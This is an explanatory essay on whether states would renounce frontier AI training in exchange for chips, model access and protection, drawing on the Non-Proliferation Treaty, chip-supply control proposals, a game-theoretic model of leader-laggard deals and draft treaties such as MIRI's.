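# Renouncing frontier AI development as a condition of joining an international regime

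## What a state would give up and what it would get

Under several proposals for the international control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a state would make a renunciation pledge, a promise that nobody under its authority will train an AI model above an agreed limit. In return, it would receive some mix of advanced chips, access to models that others have built, a share of the economic benefits, and protection. The pledge concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

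In return for renouncing frontier AI development, a state could get chips to run AI services at home and train smaller models, or access for its firms, hospitals and ministries to frontier models that stay on someone else's machines. It could also get a share of the benefits, such as money, training for engineers or subsidised data centres. Stronger states could promise to defend it, or at least not to use advanced AI against it. In every case, the state loses the ability to make the most capable systems itself and comes to depend on those who still can.

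Two published designs come close to making renunciation a condition of membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating countries would export advanced chips in quantity only to states that comply with an international agency's safety rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the other design, "NPT+" by Emery-Xu and colleagues, as a mixture of limited spread of advanced AI, norms for its use and mechanisms for sharing benefits. As far as public records show, no state has pledged to an international body that it will renounce frontier AI development. Any judgement about whether states would keep such a pledge therefore relies on analogy, above all with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states renounced nuclear weapons.

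### How a frontier model is made

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe the stages in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A company buys or rents tens of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that supplies power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. It designs a neural network, a mathematical structure with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. During the training run, the chips pass text and other data through the network and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The company then trains the model further, for instance on human judgements about which answers are good. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

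Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rough estimate is the number of chips times the operations each one performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, somewhat under half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. A run on 100,000 such chips would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under five months.

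That is also the size of the largest training run on public record. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, attributes that run to Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

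The real maximum is probably higher by now. Developers do not publish training compute for the closed models of 2026, whose weights they keep private. One more year on Epoch AI's trend would bring the largest run to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders cannot check that extrapolation. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. This works only once the model exists, which is too late for an agency that is supposed to prevent the run.

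A limit on the main training run alone would miss later training, which is a growing source of capability. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that later training typically needs much less compute than the main run. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from this later stage.

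### Why governments count chips

Governments are interested in compute because AI capability has risen fairly steadily with it. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's error on its training task falls as compute, data and model size grow. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, because the laws predict performance on particular practical tasks less well and better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability needs.

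Computing power is the input that an outside authority has the best chance of controlling. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties limit how far an authority can control the people who have it. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can refuse its use to others. Officials can count chips and rate them, usually in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Large installations are also difficult to hide because they use so much electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, though they allow that some clusters could sit underground or inside other industrial sites. Very few firms make the chips, nearly all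 of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million for all the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI owns very little of this hardware and rents most of it from cloud companies.

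Counting chips does not establish what they are used for. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and the rest for research and training. According to Epoch AI, the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so many chips are used by other organisations. These chips and data centres are dual-use compute, meaning they can be used for permitted purposes or for forbidden training. A state that gave up frontier training would still have good reason to own many of them, and might well receive more in exchange for giving it up.

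### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. An AI treaty would also need a dividing line, and one based on past achievement would reward whoever had trained large models before the cutoff.

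Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits nuclear-weapon states not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire them. Article II, the model for a pledge to renounce frontier AI development, commits non-nuclear-weapon states not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

Article III adds safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to check that nobody diverts material to a forbidden use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a division of labour in which the treaty contains the promises and the IAEA verifies them. In outline, a state declares its nuclear material, and the agency compares the declaration with its inspectors' findings and instrument readings. A shortfall suggests diversion.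 It is harder to check that the declaration is complete, because accounting cannot reveal a shortfall in material that was never declared.

Three details of Article III matter for AI. Only non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards. The safeguards cover peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere", and the same wording in an AI agreement would cover some data centres abroad. No party, nuclear-armed or not, may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Belfield bases his Secure Chips Agreement on this last rule, replacing uranium with chips.

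Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out most of what states receive in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. It affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, in conformity with Articles I and II, and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It sets no quantities, prices or delivery dates. Article V, which commentators on AI seldom mention, is a closer parallel to model access. Under it, non-nuclear-weapon states should receive the benefits of any peaceful nuclear explosions at the lowest possible charge, excluding research and development costs. They would have benefited from a device they could not own, much as a state does when it rents a frontier model from abroad.

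Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits each party only to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and is much looser than the flat prohibition in Article II. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but the decision is its own. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

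No article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers a security guarantee. The preamble only recalls the UN Charter's prohibition on the threat or use of force. States that wanted protection in return for renouncing nuclear weapons had to find it outside the treaty, so an AI agreement that guaranteed protection would go further than the NPT.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

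Belfield, like Sastry and colleagues, compares AI training to uranium enrichment. Both put a scarce physical input through a long and expensive process whose product can be used for good or harm, and in both, engineers can measure the quality of the equipment or material. Chip supply is, if anything, easier to control, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

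The nuclear comparison is weaker because a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself, as Sastry and colleagues concede. Reactors consume uranium, inspectors can weigh it, and border detectors can pick up its radiation. A chip gives off no radiation, and training does not use it up. The same chips can also switch between a bank's computing and a forbidden training run, so an inspector who finds every chip in place still cannot tell how they were used last month.

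As with centrifuges, more machines mean a faster result. At the speed assumed earlier, the chips in Colossus 2 would need about ten days for a training run the size of Grok 4's, though so large a cluster would probably lose some efficiency and take longer. A state that already had a data centre of that size could still finish well within a three-month notice period. Otherwise it would have to build one first, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest sites take about two years to build.

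Trained weights have no nuclear counterpart. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough for a state to build one, because the material and the engineering are the hard part. With AI, the hard part is training the model, and someone who obtains the weights can skip it. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with the tens of thousands used to train it. Weights can be stolen, and some developers release them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A state that renounces frontier development therefore gives up less, since it can download much of what it has agreed not to make. But access to models is also a weaker reward for joining, because suppliers cannot withhold what is already freely available.

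The other large difference between nuclear technology and AI is how easily civilian use can be separated from military use. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that nuclear technology has hard lines between the two. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has made energy agreements with nearly 50 countries on that basis. The line is less clear than the article suggests, since Japan separates plutonium for use in civilian reactors, but AI has no line even that clear. The same training run that produces a better programming assistant also produces a better tool for breaking into computers. A pledge can therefore hardly forbid training by its purpose, so proposals restrict training runs by size instead.

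AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary by Horowitz and Kahn, rejects the comparison outright, arguing that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts the precedent as useful but cautions that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI capability is growing too fast to allow that much time. IAEA safeguards did develop slowly. The first ones covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the model agreement for inspections under the NPT came some thirteen years after the agency's founding. The treaty is better evidence of the terms states will accept than of how quickly those terms could be put into effect.

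### Three different promises

Writers on AI use "non-proliferation" for promises that commit a state to very different things. One is a promise not to build. Article II of the NPT and a renunciation pledge are both promises of this kind, so under the pledge any training run above the limit is a breach, however carefully the developer conducts it.

A state could also promise to build frontier AI only under supervision. Frontier training would remain lawful as long as the developer gave notice, passed safety tests and admitted auditors. Belfield's scheme is of this kind, although its title includes the phrase "NPT for AI". His proposed agency "would not seek to prevent frontier AI development", and a state that satisfied it could keep buying chips and accumulate large amounts of compute. A government could consistently accept those terms and refuse to give up frontier development.

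Suppliers can also promise not to help others build, as they do in Article I and in the export rule of Article III. The United States imposed chip export controls with a similar aim in October 2022, but it acted alone, and the countries it targeted made no promises.

These commitments require different kinds of inspection. To check abstention, an agency has to establish that no large training run took place anywhere under the state's authority, including at sites it has not been told about. Supervised building requires inspectors inside known projects, which raises worries about trade secrets. Checking a supplier's promise mostly means examining sales records and tracing where the chips end up. Success with one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others, so we can infer little from the NPT's record on abstention about whether states would let foreigners audit a training run.

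Supporters of the exchange argue that a state unlikely to lead in AI gains more from guaranteed chips, models and protection than from an expensive attempt to build its own frontier AI. Others argue that restraint by states that are behind will not last or make the world safe unless the leading states also accept a limit. Opponents argue that a state should keep the option to build, because suppliers can cut off access later and a lost capability takes years to recover.

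## The case for trading restraint for access and protection

The case for the exchange starts with the cost of developing frontier AI. Belfield projects that a frontier training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That would require tens of millions of H100-equivalents, about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power (an influential state that is not a superpower) can match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own. A middle power that pledges not to develop frontier AI therefore gives up a project it would probably never have finished, and poorer states give up even less.

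The argument is weaker for groups of states. Brookings adds that middle powers acting together can keep meaningful technological agency, and Belfield outlines a joint project that US allies could pursue if the United States shut them out of its own. The allies could combine the Dutch and East Asian chip supply chain, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. By renouncing frontier training separately, these states would also give up the joint project.

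### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan for making chip supply conditional has four phases. In the first, the participating governments give every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and record its transfers in a registry, from manufacture to destruction. To begin with, the registry would need reports only from Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would not affect ordinary computing, because only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

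The second phase adds a chain of custody. If a chip goes missing, the last holder on record is accountable, which gives every company in the chain a reason to watch its customers. Inspectors also audit suppliers and data centres at random. A frontier training run needs so many chips that these audits would probably turn up evidence of a large diversion without inspecting every chip.

In the third phase, manufacturers build controls into the chips:

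- **Location checks.** A server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply, which arrives late if the chip is farther away than its owner declared.
- **Networking limits.** Slower connections between chips stop an owner from joining them into a large training cluster.
- **Remote enforcement.** A chip works properly only while another party keeps renewing its signed certificate.
- **Multiparty control.** A large training run can start only after several parties have approved it cryptographically.

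In the fourth phase, exporters refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to states that stay outside the international agency or fail to comply with its safeguards. A state that later complies can have its case reassessed.

This threat has force because, as Belfield points out, a generation of chips falls behind within years or even months, so a developer that wants to compete has to keep buying. A state therefore cannot rely on one large purchase, and suppliers can check whether it has kept its promises each time it places a new order.

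However, old chips can still cross a fixed compute threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in under five months could do the same years later, even if newer chips had made it uncompetitive. Cutting off the supply of new chips would punish a state that wanted to stay near the frontier, but it would not prevent a forbidden run on chips the state already had.

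### From certified regulation to renunciation

The Secure Chips Agreement regulates frontier training instead of forbidding it. At one point Belfield describes it as a ban on "excessively risky AI training runs", but whether a run is banned depends on a risk assessment. A renunciation bargain would replace the assessment with a compute threshold.

The agency would also have to look for undeclared training, not just inspect known projects. Chip imports would need a cap, or the chips would need built-in controls, because a state with unlimited unrestricted chips would have most of what it needed to break the pledge. Networking limits and multiparty control, which Belfield includes mainly to discourage smuggling, would become central.

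Suppliers would also have to promise more. Belfield's agreement forbids sales to non-compliant states but does not oblige anyone to sell to compliant ones. A state that had given up frontier training would want agreed quantities and delivery dates, as well as access to the frontier models it could no longer train itself.

Belfield concedes that withholding chips encourages smuggling, algorithms that need less compute, and domestic chip industries. He replies that American export controls already create these incentives, that most assessments found little smuggling, and that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. He wrote in 2024, so the assessments may be out of date. More efficient algorithms would be a bigger problem for a renunciation bargain, because they would let a state gain capability while staying below the threshold.

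Belfield also accepts that critics could call the scheme unfair, as they do the NPT, because it allows only some states to have a dangerous capability. He expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent losing access. He gives no separate reply to this objection, but argues that any critic must take into account the chip controls that already cover the world market and have support from both American parties. Particular controls have been less durable than this bipartisan support suggests, since Washington issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and dropped it that May. A renunciation bargain would deepen the division between states, because those that made the pledge would give up the chance, open to any state under Belfield's scheme, to qualify to train frontier models by regulating them properly.

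His third concern is that China would see the agreement as hostile. He answers that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips, while his scheme would give it a way to regain access. Even so, he thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely.

### Why a leader might pay a rival to stop

Belfield explains why buyers would comply, but a pledge also depends on whether suppliers would keep delivering. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) use game theory to ask when a leading state would keep sharing technology with a rival that had agreed not to race.

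Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of AI knowledge counted in units. The leader starts with more units. In every period, each state chooses whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and produces a new unit with probability ν. Research also has a probability φ of causing a failure, such as an accident, that lowers both states' payoffs by λ. Each advance beyond the leader's current level has a probability θ of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. After seeing the results, the state that is ahead decides how much knowledge to share.

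A unit of knowledge is worth α per period to a state that alone has it, or α/2 to each state if both have it. The first state to reach transformative AI gains τ in every later period, while the other loses κ. Both states discount future payoffs by a factor of δ, which is below 1, per period.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it passes one older discovery to the laggard, so the gap stays the same. The leader does not have to share anything when it reaches transformative AI. If the laggard does research or the leader fails to share, the deal ends for good.

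The laggard stops if the deal is worth at least as much to it as racing. Leaving out the knowledge it already has, which is worth the same either way, the deal's value to the laggard is

V = [ν(1 − θ)(α/2)D − νθκD − λφ] / [1 − δ(1 − νθ)], where D = δ/(1 − δ).

The top line contains the value of the knowledge the laggard expects to receive, the expected harm from losing the race, and the expected harm from the leader's failures. The bottom line is the sum of these terms over all the periods the deal might last.

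Stafford and Trager use the following values in one of their figures as an illustration, not as real-world estimates. Research succeeds in 40 per cent of periods (ν = 0.4), and one advance in ten brings transformative AI (θ = 0.1). A unit of knowledge is worth α = 0.9 per period, while failures reduce each state's payoff by an expected λφ = 0.25 for every period of research. The winner of the race gains τ = 1 per period, the loser loses κ = 4, and the discount factor δ is 0.95, which makes D equal to 19. In each period the laggard expects to gain 3.08 from shared knowledge, lose 3.04 from the chance that the leader wins, and lose 0.25 from failures. The total is about −0.21, which is divided by 0.088 to give −2.4 for the whole deal.

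The deal has a negative value because the laggard will eventually lose the race, but racing may be worse. Solving the model for different gaps gives these results:

| Gap in units | Laggard's value from the deal | Laggard's value from racing | Leader's gain from withholding a unit | Leader's loss from the race that follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 11.7 | Laggard races |
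| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 | Deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.6 | 8.1 | Leader withholds |

The deal works only when the gap is two, which matches the paper's result. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning to prefer a race. At three, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier. When the stakes fall (κ drops from 4 to 1), the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything in return. If failures are harmful enough, the leader may offer even a distant laggard a deal to avoid the accidents its research would cause. If ordinary advances are worth too much, no deal is possible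 at any gap.

The two sides would also have to agree on how to measure the gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a later model with a follower six months behind, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's level from how long the leader could halt and still stay ahead.

### Why monitoring need not be perfect

Stafford and Trager also test what happens when one side cannot see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but openly using a discovery would expose it, as would a failure. For some parameter values, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to make a deal. For others, for instance when transformative AI is a long way off or failures are likely or damaging, the laggard does better by staying honest, because it saves the cost of research and still receives the leader's older discoveries.

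In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader shares one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has made progress. This can also work, but an unlucky leader may run out of knowledge to share, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of AI competition, a developer's internal capabilities similarly become visible only after a delay.

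These results show that a deal can survive when one side can't monitor the other, but not that it would survive if neither side could. Stafford and Trager say that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be useful or even necessary. They think such cheating would probably be visible anyway, because it would involve hiring many people and acquiring a lot of equipment.

In the model, money may also be a poor substitute for technology. If the leader pays cash and shares nothing, the gap grows until the laggard is so little threat that the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before the payments stop, and a leader that expects that will stop paying even earlier, so the deal can collapse before it begins. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race. Cash deals do work for some parameter values, especially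 when discoveries come slowly.

Access to a model on someone else's computers may have the same weakness as cash. A state that rents a model does not learn how to build one, so the gap could keep growing. Stafford and Trager mention such access as possible compensation but do not analyse it.

The model therefore poses a problem for the argument that states far behind should accept the trade because they give up little. Sharing technology works partly because the laggard could start racing again if the leader stopped sharing. A state that is far behind has little to threaten the leader with, unless the leader fears accidents from its research.

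### Other sources of leverage

A middle power may still have something else the leading state needs. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, a Forethought essay, Davidson argues that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should secure access to American frontier AI. He does not recommend that they try to build their own. He thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that middle powers would find it very hard to catch up. He argues that they should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

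His economic argument is that AI creates value only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, expertise and relationships with suppliers. Most of these are outside the United States. If competition between AI companies keeps prices down, much of the gain should go to the people and firms that own these other things. A country without a frontier developer could then stay prosperous, but only if AI companies don't keep most of the gain.

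Davidson admits that guaranteeing access is hard and suggests several ways to do it. Middle powers could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, use American AI so widely that cutting them off would hurt American AI companies, or invest in those companies. They could also support American foreign policy, or threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, though he recognises that this threat is far outside mainstream politics. Later, they could demand the ability to disable American data centres if the US government broke its promise.

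Davidson's argument supports a renunciation pledge insofar as it suggests that a state can reasonably choose not to build frontier AI if its access is secure, though he does not propose such a pledge. But a promise not to build is worth little to the United States if the state making it was never going to build. The Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking equipment, could probably get more for continuing to supply it than for renouncing frontier AI, but most states have no such product to bargain with.

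Even states with leverage may get little for it. In late June 2026, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. According to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, they joined while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models.

### Which payments a supplier can take back

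Benefits given in return for a pledge enforce it best if the supplier can withdraw them from a state that cheats. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the benefits of AI into resources for developing it, access to finished systems, and money. A deal to renounce frontier AI development could also include security assurances.

**Chips and other resources.** A supplier cannot easily take back chips it has delivered, but it can stop sending more and might be able to disable them remotely if they had the right hardware. It can reduce or end access to chips in its own cloud, and cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to check for high-risk AI training. Nobody can take back knowledge or the training people have received. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology can narrow the gap between rivals and tempt the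 one behind to race, so providing these resources could weaken the restraint they are meant to secure.

**Access to models.** A company can immediately cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The power to cut off access would deter cheating, but it also leaves honest states dependent on the supplier, because governments can use it for reasons that have nothing to do with cheating. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) describes how the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds on 12 June 2026. Washington lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, but Ya Libnan notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

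Access to AI models already plays a part in diplomacy. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reports that Anthropic denied EU regulators access to its Mythos model, while three Japanese banks reportedly got access after the American treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. To reward a pledge, though, access has to be better than what other states can buy. Cheaper access would be a real benefit in the poorest countries, where Dennis and colleagues calculated in 2025 that a standard ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income, but those countries are also among the least likely to build frontier models.

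If the benefit is money, the supplier can stop future payments but usually cannot recover what it has already paid. The recipient can spend the money on anything, including AI development. States also have reason to doubt promises of long-term funding. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023.

**Security assurances.** A protector can withdraw its guarantee from a state that cheats, but losing protection would give that state another reason to build frontier AI. The state also cannot be sure the protector will honour the guarantee until there is a crisis. Even so, protection may matter more than technology to a state with a dangerous neighbour. When forgoing a technology is risky, Stafford and Trager expect smaller powers under a major power's nuclear umbrella to accept risks that the major powers would not.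 Davidson suggests that assurance could also come from a superintelligence designed to refuse to help the United States crush other countries. He concedes that making this truly binding would require the United States to hand military and political power to AI permanently, and that other states would find the arrangement very hard to verify.

Suppliers would therefore tend to prefer offering cloud computing and hosted models, which they can control most, while recipients would tend to prefer owning chips, which is safest for them. Chips with networking limits could be a compromise, because a state could own them and use them to run models but could not easily combine them for frontier training. However, Dennis and colleagues say that hardware-level controls still need substantial research to establish whether they are feasible and what drawbacks they have.

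## The case for a limit that also binds the leading states

If the main danger from frontier AI is that its developers lose control of it, a pledge by states that are behind does not remove it. The leading developers would keep training larger models, and a failure could harm people everywhere, including in the states that had promised to stop. Supporters of a common limit therefore want the United States and China to accept the same restriction as other states. Miotti and Wasil drafted an early treaty of this kind in 2023, with a worldwide cap on training compute.

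The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, has published a much fuller draft agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers cannot directly set a model's goals or say with certainty why it makes a particular choice. They think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would plausibly wipe out humanity. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, so they want to halt development, potentially for decades, until it can continue safely.

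Promises by other states still matter in this plan because they stop others from overtaking the leaders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A pledge by follower states alone would do little to slow American companies, which mostly race each other and Chinese companies, because the states making it would have had little chance of competing anyway. It might still help slightly if leaders took more time over safety when they had fewer rivals.

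### Who is bound and who decides

Under the MIRI draft, every party promises not to develop superintelligence or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. Nobody knows how much training compute superintelligence would take, so the draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, along with research that would make smaller runs much more capable. GPT-4 took about 20 times that much compute and Grok 4 about 500 times. Companies could keep using both models, but they could not train successors on a similar scale.

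An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections. The Council could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues keep it small because a smaller body can change the rules faster, and because no agreement would work without the United States and China.

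The common ceiling removes the NPT's division between states that may have the restricted technology and states that may not. However, the Council creates a new division between the states that run the agreement and the states that only obey it. For example, a medium-sized training run in Brazil would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Only the Council could order a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each would still use its intelligence services to watch the other.

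Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed international status, which complicates its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Rewards for members and pressure on outsiders

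Members could keep running existing models and could train small ones without approval. The technical body could exempt activities it judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, from the main limit. Private companies could keep their large data centres if they accepted monitoring, but might have to move smaller groups of chips into monitored sites.

The main reward for joining is access to hardware. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders, so China could get chips that the United States now withholds. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to get, because the Council would have to approve every transfer, even between members. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

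Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, which gives them less reason to join. The draft's commentary suggests that members could fix this by cutting off outsiders' access to rented chips and to AI models. Like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the plan uses control of the chip supply to get states to join, but under this plan the suppliers also give up frontier training.

If a member broke the rules, the Council could demand more monitoring, make it surrender hardware or call for sanctions. If a state or group kept working towards superintelligence, whether inside or outside the agreement, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means. One reason for gathering chips into known sites is to make them easier to disable.

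Force might have to come quickly, because members would keep their chips. Breakout time is how long a state would take to get what it had renounced after deciding to break its pledge. At the speed assumed earlier, the chips in Colossus 2 would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about half an hour. Getting from there to superintelligence could take much longer, but nobody knows how much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and their supply chain might extend breakout time to a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspection and a strong will to enforce the rules.

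### A coalition without the superpowers

The MIRI plan depends on the two states that would give up the most. Another proposal starts with middle powers and uses economic pressure to bring the superpowers in later. The usual alternative, called the "Vassal's Wager" in the proposal, is for a middle power to side with a superpower and hope the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning the race. Even if that hope is justified, the middle power has almost no control over whether the superpower builds its AI safely.

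The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of world economic output and 20 per cent of world population. On recent figures, the European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Until then, members would not have to confront a superpower.

Members would accept inspections and limits like those in the MIRI draft. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member carried out increasingly dangerous AI research, members would impose penalties agreed in advance, starting with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

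The drafters expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows and outsiders lose more trade. Eventually each superpower could hurt the other by joining, which might persuade both to stop racing.

The United States could undermine the agreement by pressing members one at a time, offering one country better access to AI and threatening another with tariffs or the loss of military protection. The agreement partly addresses this by having all members impose each penalty together, which spreads any retaliation across the coalition. That should help once the agreement is in force, but it does less for a government that is still deciding whether to sign and can get a separate deal from Washington. The pressure on such a government can be strong, as it was when some European governments joined Pax Silica while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models.

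The coalition would have some leverage. Scher and colleagues note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Military threats against a nuclear-armed superpower would be much less credible. The drafters accept that even complete economic isolation might fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach, so the plan would have to start early.

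### What the leaders would have to believe

Stafford and Trager's numerical example can show why a leader would find a common halt harder to accept than a deal in which only the laggard stops. If both states stop, neither pays for research, suffers a failure or loses the race, so the halt is worth 0 to each, not counting the knowledge they already have.

For the laggard, a payoff of 0 is better than the −2.4 it expects from the deal or what it expects from racing when two or three units behind. But a laggard only one unit behind would still rather race.

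The leader would lose much more by halting. Under the deal, it expects to gain 3.08 per period from discoveries, after allowing for the knowledge it shares, and 0.76 from its chance of winning the race. It spends 1 on research and loses 0.25 from failures, for a net gain of 2.59 per period. Dividing by 0.088 makes the deal worth about 29 to the leader, all of which it would give up by halting. It would prefer the halt only if the expected harm from failures were above 2.84 per period, more than eleven times the assumed figure.

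These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the disagreement is about how bad a failure would be. If a failure could kill everyone, the expected harm may easily be large enough to make stopping the better choice, but a leading state has little reason to stop if a failure means an expensive accident. Exchanging restraint for access avoids this problem because the leading state does not have to agree that its own work is too dangerous to continue.

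Leading states have sometimes given up weapons they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But the treaty did not last, even though those states could count each other's battleships. Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw. Scher and colleagues treat such precedents as evidence that an agreement is possible, not that it would work.

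### Diplomacy in late 2026

By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower AI development, but the U.S. and Chinese governments were not. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy". China's president, Xi Jinping, had warned in June of a "loss of control" of the technology, but his government also rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing saw these calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

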